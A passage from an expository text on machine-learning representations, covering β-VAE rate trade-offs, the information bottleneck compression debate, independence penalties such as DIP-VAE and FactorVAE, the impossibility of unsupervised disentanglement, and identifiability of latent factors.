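The last term cannot be negative, so the average penalty is at least as large as the mutual information between input and latent values. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A VAE whose latent values identify each of the 85 squares has an average penalty of at least 4.4 nats per image. The β-VAE weights this penalty by $\beta$ rather than setting a fixed maximum, so training adds information about an input as long as each further nat lowers the reconstruction error by more than $\beta$.

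Engineers know this trade-off from data compression, where the rate is the amount of information that a code keeps and the distortion is the error that remains. A small example shows what it does to latent units. Suppose that the data consist of three independent quantities, each following a bell curve with mean zero, with variances of 16, 4 and 0.5. Each has its own latent unit, and the decoder's output has a fixed width of 1, so that the reconstruction term is half the squared error plus a constant. For a quantity with variance $v$, a code of rate $R$ (in nats) can reduce the average squared error at best to $ve^{-2R}$, which means that each bit cuts the error to a quarter. A VAE with a linear encoder and decoder can reach this limit. The cost of one unit is therefore

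$$C(R)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,v\,e^{-2R}+\beta R$$

At $R=0$, a small amount of extra information lowers the reconstruction loss by $v$ per nat and raises the information penalty by $\beta$ per nat. If $v$ is larger than $\beta$, the best rate is $\tfrac12\ln(v/\beta)$, which leaves a squared error of $\beta$. Otherwise, adding information cannot lower the total loss, so the unit stays off.

| Variance of the quantity | Rate at β = 1 | Squared error at β = 1 | Rate at β = 4 | Squared error at β = 4 |
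|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 bits | 1 | 1 bit | 4 |
| 4 | 1 bit | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

With $\beta=1$, giving the third unit one bit would lower its squared error from 0.5 to 0.125. The lower error would reduce the loss by 0.19, but the bit would add 0.69, so training switches the unit off. Its mean is then 0 and its standard deviation 1 for every input, and the decoder's output does not depend on it.

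The data have three factors, but two units are active at $\beta=1$ and only one at $\beta=4$, so the number of active units depends on $\beta$ as well as on the data. It also depends on the scale of measurement. Recording the third quantity in millimetres instead of centimetres would raise its variance from 0.5 to 50, and it would get more bits than either of the others. In images, a factor's scale depends on how many pixels it changes and by how much, so a model could have no active unit for a small lesion on a scan but still have one for the brightness of the background.

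### The information bottleneck

An autoencoder pays for every detail that it reconstructs, including details that nobody needs. In 1999, Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed the information bottleneck, which replaces reconstruction with the prediction of a label. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, state the objective as

$$\min\;\; I(X;T)-\beta\,I(T;Y)$$

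Here $X$ is the input, $Y$ the label and $T$ the representation, for instance the activations of a latent layer. The minimum is over all encoders $p(t|x)$, which may be stochastic. $I(X;T)$ is the information that the representation keeps about the input, and $I(T;Y)$ is the information it provides about the label. The factor $\beta$ is the number of bits about the input that one bit about the label is worth, so a larger $\beta$ means less compression here, whereas in the β-VAE it means more. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) explains that, in the language of compression, $I(X;T)$ is the rate and the information about the label takes the place of the distortion.

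For example, one network has to determine whether any part of the square lies in the right half of the image. A full description of the square takes 6.4 bits, but the answer takes at most one, and an ideal representation would keep only the answer. The location of the square's right-hand edge was enough for this task in an earlier example, but it contains more information than the objective would retain.

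Applying a reversible function to the representation does not change mutual information, so this objective, like the reconstruction error, does not favour separate units for size and position. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby accept this and treat each layer as a single variable. They argue that interpreting single neurons can be meaningless because many different networks perform equally well.

### Fitting and compression

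Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby follow each layer of a network through training on the information plane, a plot of $I(T;Y)$ against $I(X;T)$, where $X$ is the input, $Y$ is the label and $T$ is the layer's activations. Each layer is a point that moves as the weights change. Because a layer computes its activations from those of the previous layer, the data processing inequality implies that it cannot contain more information about the input or the label than the previous layer does.

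Their network had fully connected layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. The final layer used a sigmoid activation function, and the others used the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped curve that flattens at −1 and 1. Each input was 12 binary digits, giving 4,096 possible inputs, and the label was yes or no, based on a symmetric mathematical rule. The rule divides the inputs into 64 groups, and inputs in the same group have the same label probabilities. A layer that kept only the input's group would need at most 6 of the input's 12 bits.

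To calculate the information, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range of each unit into 30 equal bins and counted how often each combination of bins occurred. They trained 50 networks with different starting weights and different training samples. The layers gained information about the label in the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), which Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby call the fitting phase. The layers then lost information about the input during a much longer compression phase. The 50 networks followed similar paths on the plane and ended at nearby points.

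Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attribute the compression to stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of examples. After about 350 epochs, the random differences in updates between batches became larger than the average update, and the weights began to move randomly. They argue that this random movement erases irrelevant details from the layers, and they believe compression is largely why deep learning avoids overfitting.

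However, when Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained the networks on only 5% of the inputs, the compression phase also removed information about the label, which they describe as overfitting caused largely by compression. They left open whether their findings would carry over to larger problems. For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they checked that the updates changed from steady to random in the same way, but did not calculate the information plane.

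### Changing the activation function

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), an updated version of a 2018 conference paper, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reproduced the original result with the original code, then replaced tanh with the rectified linear unit (ReLU). They divided each unit's range into 100 bins up to the largest activation reached during training. Information about the input rose steadily in all the ReLU layers, with no compression phase. They also trained larger networks on MNIST and estimated the information differently. The tanh networks compressed, but the ReLU networks did so only in the final layer, which has sigmoid units.

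Saxe and colleagues explain the difference with a single hidden unit that receives a bell-shaped input multiplied by a weight. While the weight is small, tanh is nearly linear, and the activations spread over more bins as the weight grows. When the weight is large, almost every input pushes the unit close to −1 or 1, so the activations pile up in the two outermost bins and the measured information falls to about one bit. A ReLU unit sends half the inputs to zero, but the other half spread out further as the weight grows, so the information keeps rising.

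The effect is stronger in a layer with several units. Three tanh units with 30 bins each have 27,000 possible combinations of bins. If training pushes all three outputs close to −1 or 1, only eight combinations remain in use, and the measured information cannot exceed three bits. The 4,096 inputs may still produce 4,096 different activation patterns within those eight combinations.

Saxe and colleagues also tested the proposed cause. They trained networks on the full data set at every step, which removes randomness from the updates, and the tanh networks compressed just as they had with random batches. The change from steady to random updates also occurred in networks that did not compress.

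Compression is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation (good performance on new data). In experiments with linear networks, where the information could be calculated exactly once a fixed amount of noise was assumed for the measurement, none of the networks compressed, but some generalised well and others badly. Tanh networks trained on only 30% of the data compressed and overfitted at the same time.

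Another experiment by Saxe and colleagues supports the intuition behind the theory. They gave a linear network 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that did not. Information about the irrelevant inputs grew at first and then fell, while information about the whole input showed no compression. The network did learn to ignore the irrelevant inputs, but it did so while fitting the labels, and the change was not visible in the total. Measuring information about particular parts of the input was therefore more useful than measuring the total for finding out what a latent layer contains.

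### Information that training cannot change

In an ordinary network, the same input always produces the same activations. Goldfeld and colleagues show that the mutual information between the input and a tanh or sigmoid layer is then infinite if the inputs vary continuously and constant if there are finitely many. In the finite case, almost every choice of weights gives each input its own activation pattern, so the layer identifies the input perfectly. The true value in the original experiment was therefore 12 bits throughout training. When they repeated the calculation with smaller and smaller bins, the curves approached a flat line at that value.

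The binned curves do measure clustering, however. Goldfeld and colleagues found that the binned values fall when the activations of different inputs gather in clusters, mostly of inputs with the same label. Earlier researchers had called this change in the layer's geometry compression.

Goldfeld and colleagues added a small amount of random noise to every hidden unit, during both training and use, so that the mutual information could change. On MNIST, networks with a noise level of 0.05 made 50 errors on average, the same as networks without noise, while those with a level of 0.5 made about 2,200. Small amounts of noise also left the internal representations similar to those of the ordinary network.

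Goldfeld and colleagues then trained a noisy version of the original tanh network. It compressed, and the information fell as the clusters tightened. A second version had a penalty that kept its units away from the flat ends of tanh. The clusters and the compression disappeared, but accuracy on new data was 98%, compared with 97% for the first version. In the first version, the error on new data began to rise while two layers were still compressing. These results come from one small task, and they conclude only that compression and generalisation may not be causally related.

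### The defenders' replies

The public argument began while the first paper by Saxe and colleagues was still under review. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby posted a reply, quoted by Lorenzen and colleagues, in which they wrote, "The authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". They also presented a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two further estimators and still found no compression in their own ReLU networks.

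Shwartz-Ziv (2021), whose name is spelled differently in the 2017 paper, gave a fuller answer in his doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. He objects that Saxe and colleagues used one range of bins for the whole of training, extending to the largest activation that ever occurred. The activations of a ReLU network can grow a great deal, so early in training most would fall into the lowest few bins. The measured information would then start low and rise as the activations grew, whatever the network was doing. Shwartz-Ziv argues that the bins or the noise must be adapted to each layer as training proceeds.

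*Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) tests such a method. Some ReLU networks compressed and others did not, depending on their starting weights. Sometimes compression came first, with or without a fitting phase afterwards, and the average over 50 ReLU networks showed no distinct phases. Three other activation functions that do not flatten out at both ends also produced compression, though less than tanh. These results contradict both the strong form of the criticism, that compression requires an activation function like tanh, and the original claim of two regular phases in a fixed order.

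Shwartz-Ziv accepts that the information in a network without noise is infinite or constant, but replies that researchers can add noise when measuring it. He cites the noisy networks of Goldfeld and colleagues as good stand-ins for ordinary ones. But those networks had noise during both training and use, whereas binning adds it only afterwards. Saxe and colleagues object to noise that exists only in the measurement, because it can lead to different information values for two networks that compute the same outputs.

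The thesis also overstates its support when it says that Goldfeld and colleagues found a compression phase for ReLU activations on the original data. They report almost no compression in their ReLU versions of that network. They did find compression in two networks without an activation function that flattens at both ends. One was a linear version of the same network, where the activations also formed clusters. The other had two units and used a ReLU variant called leaky ReLU, and they chose its starting weights to illustrate the effect.

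Some defenders have instead changed the quantity they measure. *PAC-Bayes Information Bottleneck* (2021) measures how much information the weights contain about the training data, and finds a fitting phase and a compression phase with linear, tanh, ReLU and sigmoid units. *Justices for Information Bottleneck Theory* (2023) concedes that ReLU networks may show only a fitting phase, and adds an auxiliary function to the theory to account for this. In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025), a reformulated objective shows clear compression phases in many cases where the standard one does not. These results may be useful, but they do not support the 2017 claim, which was about the information that a layer's activations contain about the input.

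### Measurements without binning

Lorenzen and colleagues avoided binning by training networks whose activations could take only a small number of values, so that rounding was part of the network's computation. On the original task, they could calculate the exact mutual information by counting every activation pattern over all 4,096 inputs. The output layer showed both fitting and compression. Among the hidden layers, only the last compressed with tanh, and none did with ReLU. The original observation was therefore not purely an artefact of binning, but the critics were right that some networks do not compress. Larger networks lost no information because their layers had so many possible states that each input produced a different one.

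Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) start from that last problem in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, which studies networks whose hidden units output only 0 or 1. A layer of $d$ such units has $2^d$ possible patterns, and estimating how often each occurs takes many examples. With the 10,000 test images of MNIST, they consider the estimate reliable for at most ten units. As the layer gets wider, every image soon has its own pattern, and the information estimate stops at $\log_2 10{,}000$, or 13.3 bits, whatever the true value is. An earlier experiment used layers of 20 binary units, which have about a million possible patterns, but had at most 70,000 images.

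Nothnagel and Geiger also apply this objection to Lorenzen and colleagues, because a layer of eight units with 8-bit activations has about $10^{19}$ possible patterns. The objection is a serious problem for MNIST but has less force for the original task, which has only 4,096 possible inputs, so there is no need to estimate anything from a sample.

Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 binary networks on the original task and three image datasets, using almost only layers narrow enough to measure. In a large majority of experiments, the average information over the last 50 epochs was at least 25% below its peak during training. This criterion is looser than the two phases described in 2017. In the examples they plot, the information was highest in the first epoch, with no initial rise, and in one of them compression was largely over before the layer began to gain information about the label.

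Nothnagel and Geiger found that the direction of the link between compression and generalisation differed between groups of networks. Within each group, they calculated the rank correlation between the information in a layer and the accuracy on images that the network had not trained on. It was −0.76 in one group on MNIST, where more compressed layers went with better accuracy, and 0.86 in another on images of clothing, where they went with worse accuracy. They suggest that a layer can lose information either by dropping irrelevant details or by failing to learn the task, and the amount of information in the layer does not distinguish the two.

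Their results for networks with an actual bottleneck give a reason not to equate compression with understanding. These networks passed everything through a layer of 2 to 10 binary units, and the correlation was positive in all four groups, between 0.60 and 0.86. Two binary units can form only four patterns, so they cannot distinguish ten classes. At least the narrowest bottlenecks therefore removed information that the task needed.

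Researchers still disagree about when compression occurs. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists studies on both sides, including one in which ReLU networks compressed when the task contained irrelevant information and another that found both the fitting and compression phases in the image network VGG16. The evidence rules out the general claim that deep networks first fit and then compress, and that compression is why they generalise. Many networks do compress, but compression depends on the activation function, the task and the starting weights, and in ordinary networks also on how researchers measure it.

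Information values can still suggest what a layer may be doing. In one of Nothnagel and Geiger's networks for handwritten digits, the last hidden layer had ten binary units, and therefore 1,024 possible patterns, but ended with little more than 3.3 bits of information, which suggests roughly one pattern for each of the ten digits. In another network, the last hidden layer came to contain almost as much information as the layer before it, which suggests that it was only recoding its input. Nothnagel and Geiger say that confirming this would require examining the activations themselves.

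## Making latent units independent, and why this does not fix their meaning

A β-VAE penalises all the information in its latent layer, so a large β makes the reconstruction worse. In 2017 and 2018, three groups proposed penalties on the statistical dependence between units instead. They assumed that the factors of variation are independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the others. If so, latent units that each follow one factor must be independent too, and a penalty on dependence should push a network towards such units.

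### Penalising covariance

The DIP-VAE, which Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017) introduced in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, penalises the covariances between units. If $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ are the encoder's means and standard deviations, the values $z$ that the network draws over the whole data set have the covariance matrix

$$\operatorname{Cov}(z)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{diag}\,\sigma^2(x)\big]+\operatorname{Cov}\big(\mu(x)\big)$$

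The noise in one unit is independent of the noise in another, so the first term adds only to the variances. Any covariance between two different units comes from their means. One version of the method, DIP-VAE-I, adds this penalty to the VAE's loss:

$$\lambda_{od}\sum_{i\neq j}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(\mu)\big]_{ij}^2+\lambda_d\sum_i\big(\big[\operatorname{Cov}(\mu)\big]_{ii}-1\big)^2$$

The first sum pushes the covariances towards zero. The network could also lower this sum by shrinking all the means, so the second sum keeps each unit's variance close to 1.

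DIP-VAE-II applies the same formula to the sampled values $z$. Noise then counts towards the variance, so an unneeded unit can consist entirely of noise. Kumar and colleagues recommend DIP-VAE-II when there are more latent units than factors, because DIP-VAE-I keeps every unit active and may split one factor among several units.

Like a Pearson correlation of zero, zero covariance rules out only straight-line relations, so the units may still depend on each other.

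### Penalising total correlation

Total correlation measures dependence of any kind. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the joint distribution of the latent values, $q(z)$, and the distribution they would have if every unit kept its own spread of values but varied independently of the rest:

$$\operatorname{TC}(z)=D_{\text{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\Vert\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)=\mathbb{E}_{q(z)}\left[\log\frac{q(z)}{\prod_j q(z_j)}\right]$$

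It is zero only if all the units are independent. For two units it equals their mutual information, which is $-\tfrac12\ln(1-r^2)$ if they are jointly normal with correlation $r$. A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.14 nats, and 0.99 gives about 2.

In *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) show that this quantity is already present in the ordinary VAE penalty, which splits into three parts:

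$$\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)=I(x;z)+\operatorname{TC}(z)+\sum_j D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z_j)\,\Vert\,p(z_j)\big)$$

The β-VAE multiplies all three terms by $\beta$. The β-TCVAE of Chen and colleagues multiplies only the total correlation, so increasing $\beta$ does not increase the penalty on information about the input. FactorVAE, which Kim and Mnih (2018) proposed independently in *Disentangling by Factorising*, has an equivalent objective.

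The two methods differ in how they estimate total correlation, which depends on the latent values of the whole data set. Kim and Mnih take a batch of latent points and make a scrambled copy by shuffling each unit's values separately across the batch. This preserves the distribution of each unit but removes the dependence between units. They train a second network, a classifier, to tell real points from scrambled ones. If large squares in the data were always on the right, some scrambled points would combine a large size with a position on the left, and the classifier could detect them. If $D(z)$ is the probability the classifier assigns to a point $z$ being real, the average of $\log\frac{D(z)}{1-D(z)}$ over real points approximates the total correlation.

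Chen and colleagues use a formula that needs no second network but gives a biased estimate. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2020) tested the formula in *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* and found that its estimates tended to be too low.

Both penalties did well in the papers that introduced them. FactorVAE separated the factors better than the β-VAE at the same reconstruction quality. Chen and colleagues reported that, among networks trained with their method, lower total correlation went with better separation. But they tested this relation on two data sets built so that the factors varied independently, as the penalty assumes.

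When factors are correlated, the penalty discourages the model from representing each one in its own unit. In the earlier example, people's heights and weights had a correlation of 0.5. Two normally distributed units that represented height and weight separately would have a total correlation of 0.14 nats, while units that represented their sum and difference would have none. Kim and Mnih acknowledge that defining disentanglement by independent factors suits synthetic data better than most realistic data. They also call low total correlation "necessary but not sufficient", since a latent layer that doesn't depend on its input has a total correlation of zero.

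### Drawn values and mean values

A VAE draws its latent values at random during training, but researchers who inspect a latent space usually look at the means. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) tested whether independence in the random draws carries over to the means in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, a comparison of more than 12,000 trained models. For each model, they took the latent values of 10,000 images, once as random draws and once as means. They fitted a multivariate normal distribution to each set and calculated its total correlation.

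Stronger penalties generally lowered the total correlation of the drawn values. FactorVAE was a partial exception, since its total correlation was low on all but one data set but did not fall further as the penalty grew. The total correlation of the means generally rose with the penalty, substantially for the β-VAE and β-TCVAE and less for FactorVAE.

DIP-VAE-I was the exception, with consistently low total correlation in the means, as expected from a method that penalises their covariances directly. DIP-VAE-II's means were nearly uncorrelated on some data sets, such as Shapes3D, but not on dSprites, a set of simple shapes that vary in size, rotation and position. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) adds another data set, MPI3D, on which DIP-VAE-II seemed to fail.

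A fitted normal distribution reflects only variances and covariances. Locatello and colleagues note that a high value for a measure of dependence computed from it is strong evidence that the units are dependent, but a low value may not show that they are independent. Cheng and colleagues therefore object to the conclusion that the DIP-VAE makes its units independent.

Cheng and colleagues also explain how the gap between draws and means can arise. In their example, the mean of one unit has a standard deviation of 1 across the data, and the mean of a second unit is always a tenth of the first unit's mean. The means therefore have a correlation of 1 and an infinite total correlation. The encoder then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the first unit and 1 to the second. Because most of the variation in the second unit is now noise, the correlation between the drawn values falls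 to 0.1, and their total correlation is only 0.005 nats. A penalty on the drawn values would be very small for such a pair. Cheng and colleagues prove more generally that if the means are normally distributed and the noise stays within fixed limits, the total correlation of the drawn values has an upper bound, however strongly the means depend on each other.

The second unit in this example is nearly switched off. Bonheme and Grzes (2021) found in *Be More Active!* that such units, which they call passive, account for most of the gap. In the models that Locatello and colleagues had released, the means of passive units correlate strongly with other units, but their drawn values do not. Active units have little noise, so their means and drawn values are almost the same. A unit can also be active for some inputs and passive for others, which can produce a gap.

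Bonheme and Grzes conclude that the means can still be used, though removing the passive units may help. Removing them matters for any comparison with known properties, because a correlation coefficient ignores scale. If the first unit in the example above followed size perfectly, the mean of the second would also have a correlation of 1 with size. But the spread of that mean is only a tenth of the unit's noise, so the second unit can carry no more than about 0.007 bits of information.

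### A rotation that no penalty detects

Suppose now that a penalty works perfectly and all the units are independent. They may still not follow the factors. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be two independent factors, each with a standard normal distribution, and let an encoder rotate them by 45 degrees:

$$z_1=\frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad z_2=\frac{s_2-s_1}{\sqrt2}$$

Each unit has mean 0 and variance $\tfrac12+\tfrac12=1$. Their covariance is half the variance of $s_2$ minus half the variance of $s_1$, which is zero. Jointly normal quantities with zero covariance are independent, so $z_1$ and $z_2$ are as independent as the original factors and have the same distribution. The decoder can undo the rotation exactly:

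$$s_1=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad s_2=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

The reconstruction is therefore unchanged. The covariance penalties and the total correlation are both zero before and after the rotation, and the match to a standard normal prior is perfect in both cases. But the correlations with the factors are completely different:

| | Factor 1 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 before rotation | 1 | 0 |
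| Unit 2 before rotation | 0 | 1 |
| Unit 1 after rotation | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Unit 2 after rotation | −0.71 | 0.71 |

After the rotation, each unit correlates equally strongly with both factors, and changing one unit changes both factors in the decoder's output. Rotating by any other angle would work just as well, so infinitely many pairs of units are equally good.

The normal distribution is a special case because it looks the same from every direction. If both factors are instead spread evenly between −1 and 1, then after the same rotation $z_1$ can reach its maximum of 1.41 only when both factors equal 1, and $z_2$ must then be 0. The rotated units are uncorrelated but no longer independent, so a penalty on total correlation would increase.

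Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this difference to recover independent signals from mixtures of them, such as separate voices from the recordings of several microphones. If the mixtures are weighted sums and the signals are not normally distributed, independence is enough to recover the signals up to order and scale. As Locatello and colleagues recount, Comon proved this in 1994, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence is generally not enough once the mixing can be nonlinear, as it is in the decoder of a VAE.

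### The impossibility theorem

Locatello and colleagues turn this into a theorem about disentanglement. It has the following premises:

1. There are at least two factors, $z_1,\dots,z_d$.
2. They vary continuously, with a probability density.
3. They are independent, so the density is a product: $p(z)=\prod_i p(z_i)$.

Under these conditions, there are infinitely many reversible functions $f$ that map the possible factor values onto themselves and have two properties. First, $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$. Second, almost everywhere,

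$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j}\neq 0\quad\text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

so every new variable depends on every original factor.

A learning method sees only the observations $x$, which some process $p(x|z)$ generates from the factors $z$. A second process could start from $\hat z=f(z)$, undo $f$ and then continue as before. It would generate observations with exactly the same distribution, so no amount of data could tell the two processes apart. But a representation in which each unit follows one of the factors $z$ mixes all of the factors $\hat z$. Any representation the method finds must therefore be entangled with respect to at least one of the two processes.

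The proof constructs $f$ by bringing the rotation back. It replaces each factor by its cumulative probability, the share of cases with a lower value, which makes every factor uniform between 0 and 1. It then converts these uniform values to standard normal ones, multiplies them by a rotation-like matrix without zeros, and reverses the two conversions. If $g$ is the first conversion, $h$ the second and $A$ the matrix, then

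$$f=g^{-1}\circ h^{-1}\circ A\circ h\circ g$$

For example, two factors that are uniform between 0 and 1 might have the values 0.90 and 0.60, which correspond to normal values of 1.28 and 0.25. The rotation above turns these into 1.09 and −0.73, which convert back to 0.86 and 0.23. If the first factor rises to 0.95 and the second stays at 0.60, the new variables become 0.91 and 0.16. Changing one factor changes both new variables, yet over all inputs they are uniform and independent, just like the original factors. The total correlation is zero in both descriptions, so uniform factors lose the advantage they had in the linear case.

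Locatello and colleagues say the result may not surprise readers who know the literature on ICA or causality. They think its main novelty is the explicit construction of latent spaces that are completely entangled with each other.

More refined penalties on dependence cannot avoid the problem. *A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement* (2025) still describes the aim of FactorVAE and the β-TCVAE as identifying the independent latent components that generate the data. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) splits total correlation further, into terms for groups of units. But every such term is zero when the units are independent, so these terms cannot distinguish the original factors from the scrambled ones.

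The theorem, however, concerns arbitrary generative models, and Locatello and colleagues stress that learning may still succeed in practice if real data have a structure that a method can exploit. For this to happen, the method must prefer some solutions over others, and the data must be such that the preferred solutions match the true factors.

The 85 squares, for instance, violate the second premise because their sizes and positions take discrete values. Two units can still scramble these factors. If the sizes are numbered from 1 to 5 and the positions from 1 to 17, one unit can hold the size and the other the sum of both numbers, starting again at 1 after 17. The two units are independent and together identify every image. But the decoder would have to move the square abruptly from one side to the other where the count starts again, and a preference for smooth decoders would rule this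 out. That preference would not rule out the rotation of normally distributed factors, because a rotation is perfectly smooth.

### How a VAE chooses its axes

In experiments, VAEs align their units with single factors more often than chance would explain. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, by Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019), traces this to a simplification in most implementations. The encoder's covariance matrix is diagonal, so each unit has its own noise level but the noise in different units is uncorrelated. If the encoder could produce noise clouds of any orientation, rotating the latent space would leave the loss unchanged. With a diagonal matrix, the long axes of the clouds must lie along the units, so some rotations give a higher loss than others.

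Rolínek and colleagues illustrate this with a decoder that turns two latent values $x$ and $y$ into three outputs, $4x+y$, $-3x+y$ and $5x-y$. Noise with variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ adds an average squared error of

$$50\,\sigma_x^2+3\,\sigma_y^2$$

where 50 is $4^2+3^2+5^2$ and 3 is $1^2+1^2+1^2$. When the noise is small, the VAE's penalty fixes only the product $\sigma_x\sigma_y$. If that product is 1, the smallest possible error is 24.5, which the network reaches by making $x$ much more precise than $y$. Now rotate the latent space by 45 degrees and let the decoder undo the rotation. The error becomes $30.5\,\sigma_x^2+22.5\,\sigma_y^2$, which cannot fall below 52.4. Both units now have a large effect on the output, so the network can no longer save precision on an unimportant one.

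The best rotation in this example is about 5 degrees from the original axes and lowers the error to 23.2. It makes the columns of the decoder perpendicular, so small changes in different units alter the output in perpendicular directions. Rolínek and colleagues prove that the same holds at each data point for nonlinear decoders if the active units have little noise and the decoder ignores the others. The result resembles a separate principal component analysis around each point.

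They also tested the explanation by training β-VAEs whose noise could be correlated between units. On dSprites, this lowered the average disentanglement score (on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an ordinary autoencoder. This supports the explanation, but even the standard β-VAE's score was low and varied widely between runs.

For the squares, the perpendicular axes are the right ones, position and size. Moving a square to the right brightens pixels at its right edge and darkens pixels at its left edge, while enlarging it brightens both, so the products of the two changes at each pixel sum to zero. The locations of the left and right edges describe the squares equally well but are not perpendicular, because moving either edge also changes the square's height, so both affect the top and bottom rows. A VAE should therefore tend to encode size and position rather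 than the locations of the two edges.

This may work less well on other data. For people's heights and weights, the perpendicular directions are again the sum and the difference. If two factors have equally strong, perpendicular effects on the output, rotating them leaves the columns perpendicular and equally long, so the noise does not favor one rotation over another.

Another way to break the symmetry is to replace the standard normal prior, which is the same in all directions, with one that is not. *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* reports that simple changes to the prior can improve disentanglement with little or no loss of reconstruction accuracy. The preferred axes may still not be the true factors if the assumption behind the prior does not fit the data.

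### What makes factors identifiable

Latent factors are identifiable if the data and stated assumptions determine them, apart from specified ambiguities such as their order and scale. Independence alone is not enough, so proofs of identifiability need some additional information about each observation. The example of the two rotated normal factors shows how such information can help.

One option is to use an auxiliary variable, an extra label for each observation. Suppose the label divides the data into two groups. In the first group both factors have variance 1, and in the second the first factor has variance 4 while the other still has variance 1. The rotated units $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent in the first group but have a correlation of −0.6 in the second, so a method that requires independence within every group would rule them out. This approach assumes that the factors are independent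 within each group, that the same process turns factors into observations in both groups, and that the variances change by different ratios. If both variances quadrupled, or if only the averages of the factors shifted, the method would again fail to detect the rotation.

Nonlinear decoders need a stronger argument. Bonheme and Grzes cite proofs by Khemakhem and colleagues (2020) and Mita and colleagues (2021) that a VAE can be identifiable with some supervision. The theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues uses an observed auxiliary variable, such as a class label or a time index. It assumes that the factors are independent once this variable is known, that their distributions belong to a particular family and vary enough with the variable, and that the decoder never maps two latent points to the same output. According to Bonheme and Grzes, it is only a conjecture that a VAE can be identifiable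 without supervision under specific constraints.

The order of observations in time can take the place of a label. Suppose the first factor changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between one video frame and the next, and the second changes quickly, with a correlation of 0.1. Within a frame the rotated units are uncorrelated, but $z_1$ in one frame and $z_2$ in the next have a correlation of −0.4. Requiring units to be uncorrelated across frames as well would exclude the rotation. This assumes that the factors do not influence each other over time and persist to different degrees. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) note in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that research on nonlinear ICA has moved towards such time-dependent or grouped observations.

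Information about time does not always separate the factors. SciNet, for example, required its latent units to change by a constant amount each week, but the units still mixed the angles of the Earth and Mars.

Weak supervision gives the network information about how observations are related without labelling the factors. For example, a researcher could supply pairs of images that differ in only one factor. Only one unit changes within each pair if the units match the original factors, whereas both change if the units are rotated. This works only if all the other factors stay the same within each pair and each factor changes on its own in some of the pairs. The researcher does not have to label which factor changed, but the choice of pairs still influences what the units will represent. Pairs of squares that differ only in position, or only in size, favour units for position and size. If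 the researcher instead keeps one edge of the square fixed and moves the other, the pairs favour units for the two edges.

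## Bottlenecks tied to labels or named concepts

Without labels or further assumptions, no method can tell independent factors from a scrambled version of them, but labels remove the ambiguity. Suppose every training input in the rotation example comes with labels for both factors, and the loss includes the squared difference between each unit and its factor. This term is zero for the original units. After the 45-degree rotation it averages $2-\sqrt2$, about 0.59, for each unit, so training now favours the original axes. The units then represent what the labels record, at least on inputs that resemble the labelled ones.

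### Ordering a unit by a measured property

A unit can be readable without being equal to a measured property. Attribute regularisation, which Pati and Lerch proposed for VAEs in 2021, only asks that a chosen unit increase as the property increases. Di Folco, Bercea and colleagues, in *Interpretable Representation Learning of Cardiac MRI via Attribute Regularization*, give the loss for unit $k$ and attribute $a$ as the average, over all pairs of examples $i$ and $j$ in a training batch, of

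$$\Big|\tanh\big(\delta\,(z_k^{(i)}-z_k^{(j)})\big)-\operatorname{sgn}\big(a^{(i)}-a^{(j)}\big)\Big|$$

The sign function sgn is 1 if example $i$ has more of the property, −1 if it has less and 0 if the two are equal. The constant $\delta$ sets how far apart the unit's values need to be.

If two squares have sides of 8 and 4, $\delta$ is 10, and the unit assigns them the values 0.5 and 0.1, then $\delta$ times the difference between the values is 4. The hyperbolic tangent of 4 is 0.999, so the pair adds almost nothing to the loss. If the larger square had the lower value, the pair would add almost 2. Two squares of equal size in different positions add to the loss whenever their values differ, so training reduces the unit's dependence on position. The loss does not determine the spacing between the values, so 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 for the five sizes do as well as 0, 1, 4, 9, 16.

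Di Folco and colleagues tested the method on heart scans of 5,360 people with no reported heart disease. The attributes were six volumes: those of the two ventricles and the heart muscle, each at the fullest and the most contracted point of the heartbeat. They compared a β-VAE with 128 latent units to the same kind of network with attribute regularisation:

| Measure (0 to 1) | Without regularisation | With regularisation |
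|---|---|---|
| Highest rank correlation between an attribute and a unit | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| How well one unit predicts an attribute | 0.48 | 0.88 |
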